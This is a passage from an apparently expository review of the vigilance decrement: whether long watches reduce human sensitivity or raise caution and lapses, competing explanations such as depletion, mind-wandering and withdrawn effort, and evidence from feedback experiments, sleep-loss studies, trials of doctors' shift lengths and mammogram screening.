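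Later studies have mostly failed to confirm the loss of sensitivity. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, had 129 people judge online whether the gap between two small marks exceeded a set size. Gyles and colleagues compared the first and last four minutes and found decisive evidence for more lapses, strong evidence for more caution and only "anecdotal" evidence for lower sensitivity. By a common convention, anecdotal evidence favours one explanation over another by less than three to one, and decisive evidence by more than a hundred to one. The title of Gyles's later paper, *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (2023), does not mention sensitivity.

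Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attribute most of the decrement to caution and lapses. They registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the results. But Yamani and McCarley worked on this study too, so it is not fully independent of the earlier ones.

A different task gave similar results. In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, Román-Caballero and colleagues fitted psychometric curves to ANTI-Vea results from 553 people and reported clear changes in caution and lapses but none in sensitivity. They suggest that McCarley and Yamani's participants had to remember a standard gap, and that their memory of it became less exact while their eyesight did not get worse. This would fit Parasuraman's finding that sensitivity falls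 when people must remember a standard.

The largest test of the gap task counts against that explanation, at least as a general rule. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, 356 people judged 40 gaps a minute against a limit they had to remember, with moving visual noise to make the task harder. Both of Parasuraman's conditions for a loss of sensitivity applied, but the data gave decisive evidence against such a loss. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had seemed to show one, and found that the apparent loss came from fitting the wrong kind of curve.

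They also found that guesses became rarer as lapses became more common. Both changes could occur because people who are not attending become less likely to report a signal. If they report one 30% of the time early on and 10% later, guesses will fall and lapses will rise even if attention fails equally often throughout. The sum of the two rates must rise to show that people are attending less. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* concludes that mindless responses did become more frequent.

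### Asking for an answer every time

On most vigilance tasks, an observer who does not respond may have decided there was no signal or may not have been attending. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, separated these possibilities by requiring an answer to every event. People watched a stream of images and judged whether each one was short or long. Short images lasted 1.64 seconds and made up 90% of the stream. Long images lasted 2.04 seconds.

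Across successive blocks of about five minutes, people reported fewer of the long images and made fewer false alarms. The criterion rose by an estimated 0.068 per block. Sensitivity (d′) changed by an estimated −0.022 per block, with a 95% interval from −0.061 to 0.016, so the experiment found no reliable change but could have missed a small one. People also left more images unanswered over time, but this was not the main reason the criterion shifted. Missing answers may undercount lapses, because a daydreaming person can keep pressing "short" out of habit.

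A year earlier, the same laboratory had found that sensitivity (d′) did fall, and that the criterion rose. In that experiment, reported in Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a similar stream but responded only to the long images. Two differences between the experiments could explain why the results disagree, separately or together. The earlier design did not record inattention, which may have looked like a loss of sensitivity. Its images also lasted 0.8 or 1.2 seconds, so events came about twice as fast as in the newer experiment.

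Requiring constant answers also makes the task less like a radar watch. Klein and Feltmate recount that the psychologist Don Norman urged Jerison to redesign vigilance experiments so that observers made more false alarms. Jerison replied that few false alarms might be part of vigilance, and that a task redesigned to produce more might no longer be suitable for studying it. Pressing a key every two seconds might likewise change the task by engaging people who would otherwise have drifted off while waiting for a rare signal.

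### What a fall in hits leaves open

Growing caution is the best-supported change. It appears in experiments with lights, sounds, words and images, including several with enough false alarms to measure caution properly. The evidence for lapses is newer and comes from fewer tasks, but researchers consistently find them when they use signals that an attentive person should rarely miss. A fall in sensitivity is much less certain than See and colleagues believed in 1995.

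Mackworth and Taylor's forced-choice result is still hard to dismiss, because neither caution nor a shortage of false alarms can explain it. Lapses of attention might explain it, since someone who misses an event must guess. An observer who chooses correctly between two options 90% of the time while attending, but guesses on 20% of trials, will be right only 82% of the time overall. To rule out lapses, a researcher would need to include some very easy choices and see whether people began to get those wrong too.

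Klein and Feltmate reject the idea that sensitivity never falls. They recommend repeating Parasuraman's comparison of different tasks with methods that avoid the known artefacts. The recent studies cover only a few tasks, and none of them closely resembles following a faint, moving echo for two hours.

The same ambiguity affects any detector. A smoke alarm that sounds for fewer fires may have a dirty sensor, a higher threshold or a loose battery connection that sometimes cuts out, and counting the missed fires will not show which. Likewise, a language model that checks an agent's log might flag fewer faulty steps towards the end because it distinguishes them less well from correct ones, flags only the clearest cases or skips some entries. To find out which, a tester could plant faults ranging from subtle to obvious throughout the log, and also count how often the model flags correct steps.

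## Why people decline: depleted resources, monotony or withdrawn effort

Late in a watch, observers require more evidence before they respond, and they more often fail to pay attention at all. Psychologists disagree about whether the cause is depleted resources, monotony that lets the mind go blank or drift to other things, or withdrawn effort. Those who favour withdrawn effort also disagree about whether people's control over attention weakens or carrying on no longer seems worth the effort.

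### Resource depletion

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues that vigilance tasks are demanding. Psychologists used to think the opposite, and many blamed the decrement on falling arousal in an understimulated observer. In the paper's theory, a person has a limited capacity for processing information. Every judgement uses some of it, and because events keep coming, it has no time to recover. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) compares this capacity to "reservoirs of energy". If the theory is right, watching should feel like hard work, harder tasks should produce a steeper decline, and performance should recover with rest.

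Grier, Warm and colleagues measured how hard vigilance work feels in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003). They had 64 students act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Three dots appeared on a screen every three seconds, and in 5% of the displays one of the outer dots was too far from the middle one, which meant the part was faulty. Half the students pressed a key for faulty parts. The others pressed for every good part and held back for a faulty one, which was meant to make the work automatic. Both groups rated their workload near the top of a 100-point scale on average, while people who had sorted playing cards rated theirs near the bottom. The inspectors also ended up more distressed and less engaged than the card sorters.

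The card sorters had worked for only four minutes, so session length partly explains the contrast. More importantly, a high rating does not show that a resource has been depleted. A task can feel hard because it uses up capacity or because a person has to keep bringing their attention back to something dull.

Blood flow in the brain offers less subjective evidence. Warm and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mayleben's team used ultrasound to track the speed of blood in a main artery on each side of the brain while people compared lines for 30 minutes. Blood flow slowed as detections fell. It stayed steady in people who looked at the same display with nothing to do, so simply watching the screen does not explain the change. Blood flow was also faster overall when people had to remember a standard length, particularly on the right side, whereas a general change in heart rate or blood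 pressure should have affected both sides equally.

Working brain tissue produces carbon dioxide, which widens blood vessels and speeds up blood flow, so slower flow suggests the tissue is doing less. But blood flow would also slow in people who still had their full capacity but had stopped using it.

The evidence that harder tasks produce a steeper decline is mixed. Hemmerich and colleagues cite several studies in which greater demands made the decrement worse. In *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026) had 30 adults compare lines either with each other or with a remembered length, and expected the same result. They used pilot tests to make the two tasks equally difficult, with a d′ of 2. Accuracy fell from about 91% in the first quarter of the trials to 89% afterwards, with no reliable difference between the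 tasks. People made more false alarms when they did not have to use memory. The experiment gives the theory no support, but with so few people and such a small decline, it could have missed a modest difference in steepness.

### What rest restores

Mackworth's observers recovered after a half-hour break, but a break relieves boredom as well as strain. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) tried to separate these effects by varying what people did during an interruption. In their larger experiment, 521 students watched for small ovals that appeared slightly too far from the centre of a screen. After about three and a half minutes, some rested for 106 seconds while the screen showed the time left. Others continued with the ovals or switched to a different task. Everyone then finished with the oval task.

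| Activity during the interruption | Change in sensitivity (A′) | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | +0.053 | −12 ms |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | +4 ms |
| Watching for a letter | +0.004 | +25 ms |
| Remembering the positions of dots | −0.011 | +18 ms |
| Continuing with the ovals | −0.043 | +41 ms |

Helton and Russell argued that people recover less when the interrupting task uses the same mental processes as the main one. Rest should therefore help most, followed by remembering letters, which involves neither spatial memory nor a long watch. Watching for a letter and remembering positions each share something with the main task, so they should rank below remembering letters, in either order. Both measures followed this pattern.

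Five activities can be ranked in 120 ways, two of which fit the theory, so Helton and Russell put the probability of a chance match at 1.7%. But almost any theory would predict rest first and continuing last. That leaves six possible orders for the other three activities, two of which fit, so the probability of a chance match is one in three. Sensitivity and response time were measured in the same people, so the second match is weaker evidence than a match in an independent experiment would be.

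There is stronger evidence that rest helps. In a separate experiment with 266 students, A′ rose after a rest but fell in students who continued the task and in those who switched to watching for a letter. If boredom alone caused the decline, a countdown would have to be more stimulating than a new memory game. Helton and Russell concede that people may have daydreamed while resting. If daydreaming competes with the task for attention, daydreaming freely might help someone concentrate afterwards, even if they had not depleted any resource. A′ can also change when only caution has changed, so the improvement may not be entirely in sensitivity.

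### What the resource might be

Critics have long objected that depletion theory is circular. If falling performance is the only sign that a resource has run low, "resource" is just another name for the decline. Helton and Russell accept that depletion theorists have often been unclear about what runs out. They propose that the resources are particular mental processes, including working memory, and reject the idea that vigilance drains a general supply of willpower.

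Some evidence suggests that such resources are specific to the type of information being processed. Helton and Russell describe an experiment by Caggiano and Parasuraman in which people watched for visual signals while also holding information in memory. Their detections declined when they had to remember locations but not words. Hemmerich and colleagues note that other researchers found no effect of memory load even when both tasks used the same kind of information. Two tasks could also interfere because they compete for the same mental processes, not because they use up a supply.

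Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, argue that the resource is physical. Neurons get most of their energy from glucose in the blood. When they fire too fast for this supply to keep up, they draw on glycogen, a stored form of glucose, in nearby support cells called astrocytes. Guidetti and colleagues propose that a long watch empties these stores in the brain regions that do the task, so neurons there must fire more slowly and errors build up. Other regions keep their stores, which could explain why a tired observer can still daydream.

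Support for this proposal is weak. Guidetti and colleagues cite a study by Cox's team as showing that sustained attention can lower blood glucose from 7 to 4 millimoles per litre. But the whole brain shares the bloodstream, so a drop there would not affect only the regions that do the task. Hemmerich and colleagues cite research in which low blood glucose did not impair sustained attention. Glycogen might have made up the shortfall, but this is hard to test without measuring glycogen in the working brain.

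Guidetti and colleagues also cite experiments in which weak electric currents applied to the scalp improved vigilance. They present two of these as confirming a prediction about theta waves, a slow brain rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles per second. But they report that both experiments used currents at 40 cycles per second, far above that range.

Hemmerich and colleagues describe a model that combines limited energy with choice. In this model, the brain draws on its glycogen only when a task seems worth the energy, so performance can fall before the glycogen runs out and recover when the stakes rise. Another proposal is that the feeling of effort protects the brain from damage that prolonged intense control might cause. A person would then slow down while they still had energy left, as a runner may ease off before an injury.

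### Monotony, mindlessness and mind-wandering

In 1997, Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed the mindlessness account, which holds that people fail at vigilance tasks because the tasks are repetitive. In their view, when signals are rare and everything else looks alike, the mental system that supervises attention disengages and the person responds by routine. They tested this with the Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which pressing a key becomes a habit. People who described themselves as absent-minded in daily life did worse on it.

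Grier and colleagues point out that absent-minded people did as well as others on a traditional vigilance task but found it more demanding, which suggests that they were compensating with extra effort. The factory inspection experiment is a more direct test, because half of the students did a routine version like Robertson's. If routine made them mindless, they should have found the work lighter and worried less about how they were doing. But they reported as much strain and worry as the other students, and their detections declined less.

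Variety does not always prevent the decrement. *Natural scene stimuli and lapses of sustained attention* describes a decline in an experiment with natural scenes that did not repeat. Participants found the task demanding and were actively engaged in it.

People's own reports also fit badly with the idea that the mind goes blank. When experimenters interrupt a task to ask people what they are thinking about, people report more unrelated thoughts as time goes on. This led other researchers to propose that attention moves from the task to a person's own thoughts. Schwartzman and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, found that sensitivity fell and mind-wandering rose during an online test of about ten minutes. People whose mind-wandering increased tended to get worse at the task, but this link does not show whether people miss signals because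 they are daydreaming or start daydreaming because they can tell they are doing badly.

Depletion theory has trouble explaining why mind-wandering increases during a long task. Daydreaming also uses mental capacity, so it should become rarer as capacity runs out. This is a problem for theories that assume a single shared supply, but not for the glycogen proposal, which assumes each brain region has its own.

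Results from more engaging tasks are also hard to explain with depletion theory. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people did better when experimenters varied the signals or added steps to the work. The theory would predict a steeper decline, because extra work should use up capacity faster. In one study, performance declined when the mental load was low or high but held steady when it was moderate, although researchers have not always replicated this result.

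These findings are compatible with reports of hard work if a task can be both boring and effortful. A dull display may be tiring to watch because nothing in it holds attention. The workload ratings count against mindlessness, since people who had stopped trying should not feel so much strain, but they fit mind-wandering if people have to keep bringing their attention back to the task. The improvement on engaging tasks counts against simple depletion, but it does not prove that monotony is the cause, because making a task more interesting can also make its signals easier to learn or notice.

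### Constant capacity and weakening control

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, proposed that a person's total capacity does not change during a watch. Mind-wandering is the default state and uses the same capacity as the task, so staying on task requires executive control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and hold back competing thoughts and actions. As control weakens, more capacity goes to mind-wandering.

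Suppose an observer gives 90% of their capacity to the task at first, and this share falls by five percentage points every ten minutes. Performance begins to suffer after an hour if the task needs 60%, but after only 20 minutes if it needs 80%. The harder task declines sooner even though nothing has run out, so evidence that difficulty makes the decrement worse can fit either this theory or depletion. The example also shows how someone can daydream during an easy task without making mistakes.

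The theory does not fully explain why control weakens. One suggestion is that people adopt less effortful strategies as they adjust to how rare the signals are, but Hemmerich and colleagues consider this too abstract. If control weakened because using it consumed a resource, the theory would become another version of the depletion account.

Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, tested whether executive control and vigilance decline together. They reanalysed results from 589 people who had taken the 33-minute ANTI-Vea test. On most trials, people reported the direction of a central arrow and ignored the arrows beside it. People respond more slowly and make more mistakes when the other arrows point the opposite way, and a larger effect indicates weaker control. The test measures vigilance by how often people notice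 an arrow that is out of line and how fast they stop a countdown.

Over the session, interference grew, which suggests that control weakened, and people noticed fewer of the misplaced arrows. Detections fell more steeply among people whose control weakened most, but the correlation between the two changes was only −0.14, so one accounted for about 2% of the variation in the other. Detections fell even in the third of participants whose control improved the most. On the countdown, these people slowed slightly more than those whose control had weakened, although the difference could have been chance.

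Both declines are hard to measure precisely in one person, and measurement error could have hidden a stronger link. Luna and colleagues found a similar relationship between control and detections in a separate set of data, so the link is probably real. They still conclude that something besides weakening control must contribute to the decrement. They also describe an experiment in which Satterfield's team tried to wear down people's control before a vigilance task. The attempt made no difference to how performance changed over time.

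### Opportunity cost and adaptive gain

Robert Kurzban and colleagues suggested in 2013 that people might withdraw effort while they still have the capacity to continue, because attention given to a display is not available for anything else. According to their opportunity-cost model, people weigh, usually without being aware of it, the value of continuing against the value of whatever else they could be doing or thinking about. The feeling of effort reflects the value of what they are giving up. An uneventful watch offers little in return, so they gradually give it less attention.

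The opportunity-cost model explains how a dull task can feel like hard work. *Switching between a computer monitor and virtual reality* (2026) notes that people often find a task more effortful as it goes on, but in some studies they report putting in less effort. Both could happen because the person has fewer resources left, as in a simple depletion theory, or because alternatives to the task have become more attractive, as in the opportunity-cost model.

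If people are withdrawing effort, a better reason to continue should slow the decline. In *Inattention over time-on-task*, Drody and colleagues (2025) gave some participants motivating instructions before a memory task during which they could use other media. In two studies, these participants' performance fell less over time, and their use of other media rose less. Luna and colleagues describe a study by Esterman's team in which the prospect of losing a large sum for a mistake also reduced the decrement. However, Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that rewards improve performance only for a short time.

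High stakes do not always prevent a decline. The wartime radar operators were highly motivated and still missed submarines. Kurzban's supporters could reply that after hours without an echo, each further minute of watching seems less worthwhile, however important the patrol is. But unless researchers measure how worthwhile the task seems separately from performance, they can explain any result by saying that its perceived worth must have changed. That reasoning is circular, and critics make the same objection to depletion theory.

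Adaptive gain theory proposes a brain mechanism for losing interest in a task. The locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem, releases noradrenaline, which changes how strongly other neurons respond to their inputs. While a task seems worthwhile, short bursts of noradrenaline strengthen the response to important events. When the task becomes less rewarding, the background level rises and the bursts weaken. The person then becomes more responsive to everything else, which helps them find something better to do but makes them more likely to miss a signal.

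People also perform poorly when activity in the locus coeruleus is very low, because they are drowsy or disengaged. A rise in missed signals is therefore not enough to confirm the theory. Researchers would have to show that background activity rose before performance fell, since a fall in activity would fit the older theory that monotony lowers arousal.

### Three experiments with feedback

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tried to distinguish depletion from withdrawn effort. Under both theories, feedback could improve overall performance, because people who see their scores may try harder. But if the decrement comes from depletion, trying harder does not restore the limited supply, so people with feedback should start from a higher level and decline at least as steeply. If it comes from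 withdrawn effort, feedback could also slow or stop the decline.

In all three experiments, students watched for a zero among Ds and backward Ds. A new character appeared about once a second for 40 milliseconds, and one in six was a zero. During a ten-second pause after every 90 characters, students with feedback saw an accuracy score based on their hits and false alarms, while the others saw only a countdown to the next block.

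| Students | Length | Fall in d′ per block, no feedback | Fall in d′ per block, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 595 at Arlington and Arizona State | 9 minutes | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 99 at Arlington | 18 minutes | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 281 at Notre Dame, first half of the task | 9 of 18 minutes | 0.04 | 0.07 (not reliably different) |

In the 9-minute experiment, much of the difference between the groups arose between the first two blocks, when sensitivity rose with feedback and fell without it. This is partly why feedback seems to have nearly abolished the decrement. From the second block to the last, sensitivity fell in both groups, by 0.50 standard deviations without feedback and 0.27 with it. Students in the feedback group had also seen their scores and their rank against other people on earlier tasks in the same session, so the result may not be due entirely to the scores shown during the vigilance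 task.

The 18-minute experiment at Arlington gives clearer evidence that feedback reduces the decline but does not eliminate it. Sensitivity did not rise significantly after the first block, and feedback still slowed the decline when Robison and colleagues excluded that block. From the first block to the last, sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and 0.40 with it. Feedback also reduced the shift towards caution in both this experiment and the shorter one. None of the experiments varied how easy the signals were to see, so Robison and colleagues could not tell how much of the apparent loss of sensitivity came from lapses.

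The Notre Dame experiment tested why feedback works. One group received feedback throughout, another for only the first half, and a third not at all. If feedback works by motivating people, its benefit should disappear once it stops, whereas the benefit should last if feedback teaches people to notice when they are slipping. However, feedback had no effect. Sensitivity declined in all three groups, and motivation ratings fell by similar amounts.

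Robison and colleagues looked for an explanation in the students' scores on reasoning tests. Notre Dame students scored higher on average than those in the 9-minute experiment. When the researchers combined the two experiments, feedback helped students with low reasoning scores most and those with the highest scores hardly at all. They suggest that strong reasoners may already keep track of their own performance. However, they looked for this pattern only after finding no effect of feedback, and the students may have differed in other ways. The suggestion also doesn't explain why the Notre Dame students' performance declined, which should not have happened if they already noticed when they were slipping and could correct it.

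Earlier research on feedback is also inconsistent. Robison and colleagues list many studies in which feedback reduced or removed the decrement, some in which it only raised overall performance, and four in which it did not help. In one study, soldiers who had trained with feedback to spot roadside bombs did better in a later test without feedback, but their performance still declined during the test.

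### How a depletion theorist can reply

The two experiments in which feedback worked are evidence that depletion alone doesn't explain the decline. Students with and without feedback judged the same characters at the same pace, with equally long pauses, and those with feedback were probably working at least as hard. If depletion were the only cause, their sensitivity should have fallen at least as fast as that of the students without feedback.

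A depletion theorist can answer that people do not always use all the capacity they have left. Suppose everyone starts with 100 units and has 10 fewer in each new block, and the task needs 60. Students with feedback use everything available, so they still have just enough in the fifth block. Students without feedback use only 70% of what is left, which gives them 70 units in the first block, 63 in the second and only 56 in the third. Only their performance declines over the five blocks, although both groups lose the same capacity. If this is right, feedback should stop working sooner on harder tasks. Robison and colleagues propose testing this by varying the difficulty.

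Feedback might also have helped students learn to recognise the zeros, so that each judgement used less capacity. Sensitivity rose after the first block of the 9-minute experiment, which could be a sign of such learning. But Robison and colleagues doubt that a judgement this difficult could become automatic in 10 or 20 minutes. They also cite studies in which false scores improved performance, and one in which people declined less when they rated themselves. False scores and self-ratings don't give people accurate new information about which characters are zeros, so learning is unlikely to explain every benefit of feedback.

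Recovery during the pauses also doesn't easily explain the difference between the two groups of students. Both had the same ten seconds, and it is unclear why reading a score would be more restful than watching a countdown.

The most convincing of these replies assumes that people choose how much of their remaining capacity to use. It adds withdrawn effort to the depletion account, so the remaining disagreement is about whether capacity also shrinks. Helton and Russell's results suggest that rest restores something, while the feedback results suggest that feedback can prevent much of the decline without extra rest. Lupiáñez and colleagues likewise conclude that several causes probably combine, and that their importance varies with the person and the task.

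Researchers could compare the causes more directly by waiting until people's performance has declined, then giving some a strong incentive without a rest and others a rest without an incentive. If the incentive fully and lastingly restored performance, there would be little reason to think that capacity had shrunk. In an experiment by Reteig's team, described by Luna and colleagues, an unexpected offer of money after an hour of work improved performance but did not fully reverse the decline. The remaining loss could have been depleted capacity, or the money may not have been enough to make people try their hardest.

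## How time at work, fatigue and lost sleep change errors

Most experiments on the causes of the vigilance decrement lasted less than an hour. People who monitor things for a living may also be short of sleep, awake when they would normally be in bed, or many hours into a shift. People often call all of this fatigue, but the causes differ, and so do some of the errors.

### Kinds of fatigue

| Kind | Cause | How researchers measure it |
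|---|---|---|
| Time on task | Working without a break | Compare early and late performance in one session |
| Sleep loss | Too many hours awake, or several short nights | Repeat a short reaction test as the sleep debt grows |
| Time of day | The body's 24-hour rhythm | Repeat the same test through the day and night |
| Active fatigue | Continuous, demanding work | Compare ratings, body signals and performance before and after the work |
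| Passive fatigue | Long monitoring with little to do | Track pupil size, mind-wandering and responses to unexpected events |

Long hours at work, fatigue and lost sleep often occur together. A nurse at the end of a night shift has worked for many hours, has been awake for even longer, and is working at a time when the body is ready for sleep. Lim and Dinges describe an experiment that helps separate the effects of time awake from those of time of day. People stayed awake for 88 hours and took the psychomotor vigilance test repeatedly. Their performance worsened as the hours passed, but it also rose and fell with the time of day. After 48 hours awake, people can do better in the morning than they did the night before, when they had been awake for less time.

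The distinction between active and passive fatigue comes from research on driving. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, link active fatigue to high mental load and passive fatigue to low arousal during dull work, such as supervising a car that steers itself. They describe an experiment by Körber's team in which people monitored a simulated self-driving car. Over time, their pupils narrowed, their minds wandered more and they tended to respond more slowly to unusual sounds.

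Chong and Baldwin doubt that active fatigue means running out of energy, because the brain uses about as much energy at rest as it does during a demanding task. They suggest that connections between neurons strengthen with use until sleep resets them, which would give active fatigue something in common with sleep loss. But Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour, without sleeping, so this idea cannot easily explain the decline over an ordinary watch.

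Body signals do not give a clear measure of fatigue either. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, tested 14 professional train drivers in a simulator and 6 on real trains. The drivers drove, spent an hour on a demanding memory task and drove again. In both settings, their heart rhythm was more variable and their breathing slower on the second drive. Brain waves, skin conductance, blinks and behaviour showed no clear pattern. The study had so few drivers that it could easily have missed a change in behaviour. It was also meant to detect passive fatigue, but an hour of memory work seems more likely to cause active fatigue.

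Many trains have a simpler check, a pedal or button that drivers must keep pressing to show they are awake. Bosch and colleagues cite research in which drivers learned to press it automatically, so they could pass the check while paying little attention to the track.

### What lost sleep does to responses

The standard psychomotor vigilance test lasts ten minutes. A running millisecond counter appears at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, and the person presses a button to stop it, then sees their response time for one second. A response that takes more than half a second counts as a lapse, and a press when there is no counter counts as a false start.

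People who have lost sleep respond more slowly overall and have more lapses. Lim and Dinges report that volunteers who spent eight hours in bed each night for two weeks had almost no lapses in daytime tests, while those allowed only four or six hours had more. Volunteers who lapsed more often also tended to have longer lapses, with a correlation of 0.75.

Lim and Dinges suspect that many lapses are an exaggerated form of the slow responses that rested people sometimes make. Other lapses are actual sleep. In one experiment, 14 adults stayed awake for 42 hours and took a 20-minute version of the test every two hours. At midnight, after 16 hours awake, they began to have 30-second gaps without a response, and these gaps were most frequent at 7 a.m. They do not occur in people who have had enough sleep. Response times rise steadily over the five minutes before a gap, so a monitoring system might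 give some warning.

False starts also become more common, at the same times of day as lapses. On a long watch, by contrast, people usually become more cautious and make fewer false alarms. False starts and false alarms are only loosely comparable, though, because the psychomotor test has no non-signals to mistake for signals. Lim and Dinges suggest that sleepy people may press too soon because they are trying to compensate for drowsiness, but researchers have done little work on this.

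Lost sleep also makes performance erratic. Lim and Dinges favour the explanation that an involuntary drive to fall asleep competes with the effort to stay alert, so a normal response can come just before a very late one. The average response time can hide this variation. Nine responses of 250 milliseconds and one of 2,750 average 500, the same as ten responses of 500, but a driver with the first pattern would usually brake quickly and occasionally brake far too late.

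Lost sleep also makes performance decline faster with time on task, enough for researchers to measure the decline within the first few minutes of a test. They usually calculate the slope of response speed, where speed is one divided by response time. As people stay awake longer, the slope first becomes steeper. Then even their first responses slow down, which leaves less room for decline, and the slope levels off before steepening again. A shallower slope can therefore accompany worse performance. Someone who goes from 4.0 to 3.4 responses per second declines more than someone who goes from 3.0 to 2.8, but the second person is slower throughout.

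Dull tests may exaggerate how much tiredness affects more interesting work. Lim and Dinges cite an experiment by Richter's team in which performance declined more on a monotonous clock test than in a driving simulator. They also describe a theory that people need less deliberate effort to stay engaged with a complex task, which would explain why sleep-deprived people often do worst on the simplest tests.

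Reaction tests do not measure how well people notice and correct their own mistakes, which matters in longer work. On the psychomotor test, a person cannot correct a response after pressing the button, whereas a doctor who orders the wrong dose may still have time to catch the error. Bosch and colleagues cite studies that link mental fatigue with poorer error detection.

### Two trials of doctors' hours

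Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, tested whether shorter shifts would reduce errors by interns, doctors in their first year of training after medical school. The trial took place in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, three interns shared the work, stayed overnight every third night and could be on duty for up to 34 hours in a row. On the new schedule, four interns shared the work and were on duty for at most about 16 hours in a row. Each intern worked the traditional schedule in one unit and the new schedule in the other, with the pairing decided at random.

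Doctors followed the interns day and night and recorded possible errors. Two other doctors then judged each incident without knowing which schedule the intern was on.

| Interns' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | Traditional schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| All | 136.0 | 100.1 |
| Medication errors | 99.7 | 82.5 |
| Diagnostic errors | 18.6 | 3.3 |
| Caught before reaching the patient | 70.3 | 55.0 |
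| Reached the patient but caused no detectable harm | 44.8 | 28.6 |
| Caused harm | 20.9 | 16.5 (not reliably different) |

Interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule. The difference in diagnostic errors was large, but it is based on only 24 errors on one schedule and 3 on the other.

The trial provides little evidence about whether tired interns were worse at checking their own work. Of the errors that caused no harm, 61% on the traditional schedule and 66% on the new one were caught in time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors caught many of them, and the trial did not change their hours.

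The study also does not show which kind of fatigue mattered, because the new schedule removed the longest shifts, cut the working week by nearly 20 hours and gave interns almost an extra hour of sleep a day. The doctors who recorded the errors knew which schedule was in force, and this may have influenced what they noticed.

Landrigan and several of the same researchers published a larger trial in 2020, with the opposite result. Six children's intensive care units each spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of 16 hours or less, in random order. The trainees were more experienced than interns, and most worked on only one schedule. Trainees on the shorter shifts slept about 53 hours a week instead of 49, but made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days instead of 79.0. Errors increased at three hospitals, stayed about the same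 at two and decreased at one.

The probable reason is workload, because the shorter shifts left each trainee with an average of 8.8 patients instead of 6.7. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* reports that the units with the heaviest workloads before the trial did worst on the new schedule. In the 2004 trial, the fourth intern had kept the workload from rising. When the researchers adjusted the 2020 results for the number of patients per doctor, shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors.

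This explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomly assigned schedules, not workloads, so other differences between the hospitals could have contributed, such as how well doctors handed over patients between shifts. Handovers had been a problem even in the successful trial, where the night intern often did not know important details about patients the day intern had admitted.

Shorter shifts do not always make doctors more alert. In the systematic review *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, one randomised trial found that shorter shifts reduced sleepiness and failures of attention, but several others found no difference in sleepiness or fatigue.

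Workload also affects simple precautions such as hand cleaning. *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* draws on 42,349 occasions when hospital staff should have cleaned their hands. Compliance was steady until staff had nearly 30 such occasions an hour, and then it fell. In *High Bed Occupancy Rates in Internal Medicine Departments*, which covers 12,736 occasions, compliance was 1.3% lower for each 10% increase in bed occupancy. If compliance drops late in a shift, researchers need to compare equally busy hours before attributing the drop to fatigue.

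### Reading mammograms

Reading mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, is closer to a radar watch. Only about one woman in a hundred has cancer, and a reader may examine dozens of cases in a row. In England two readers examine each woman's images, and both usually go through the cases in the same order. If both become less vigilant as they go, they will be least vigilant for the same women.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested an inexpensive remedy in which the second reader goes through the batch in reverse. The trial involved 360 readers at 46 screening centres and images from 1,194,147 women. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. They disagreed no more often when the orders differed, though we would expect more disagreement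 if each was catching cancers that the other had been too tired to see.

This result alone does not rule out a decrement. Half of the batches covered 35 women or fewer, which a reader could finish in roughly 20 to 40 minutes. At most centres, the second reader could also look up the first reader's decision.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) later analysed the same trial in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, joining successive batches into sessions of up to 200 cases with no break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women readers recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, mainly because there were fewer false alarms. The average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The share of cancers that readers found did not change significantly.

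The readers became more cautious, as observers do in the laboratory, without a corresponding change in sensitivity (d′). Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that this did little harm because readers begin a session by recalling many women with only minimal signs of cancer, so a stricter criterion mostly spares healthy women unnecessary tests.

Readers could still have become slightly worse at finding cancers during a session. For every five further women, the odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by an estimated 0.998, with a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, the odds would fall by about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, readers found about 5% fewer cancers by the hundredth case and raised 19% fewer false alarms. But that study left out missed cancers, so it could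 not show whether readers had missed more of them or had seen fewer women with cancer.

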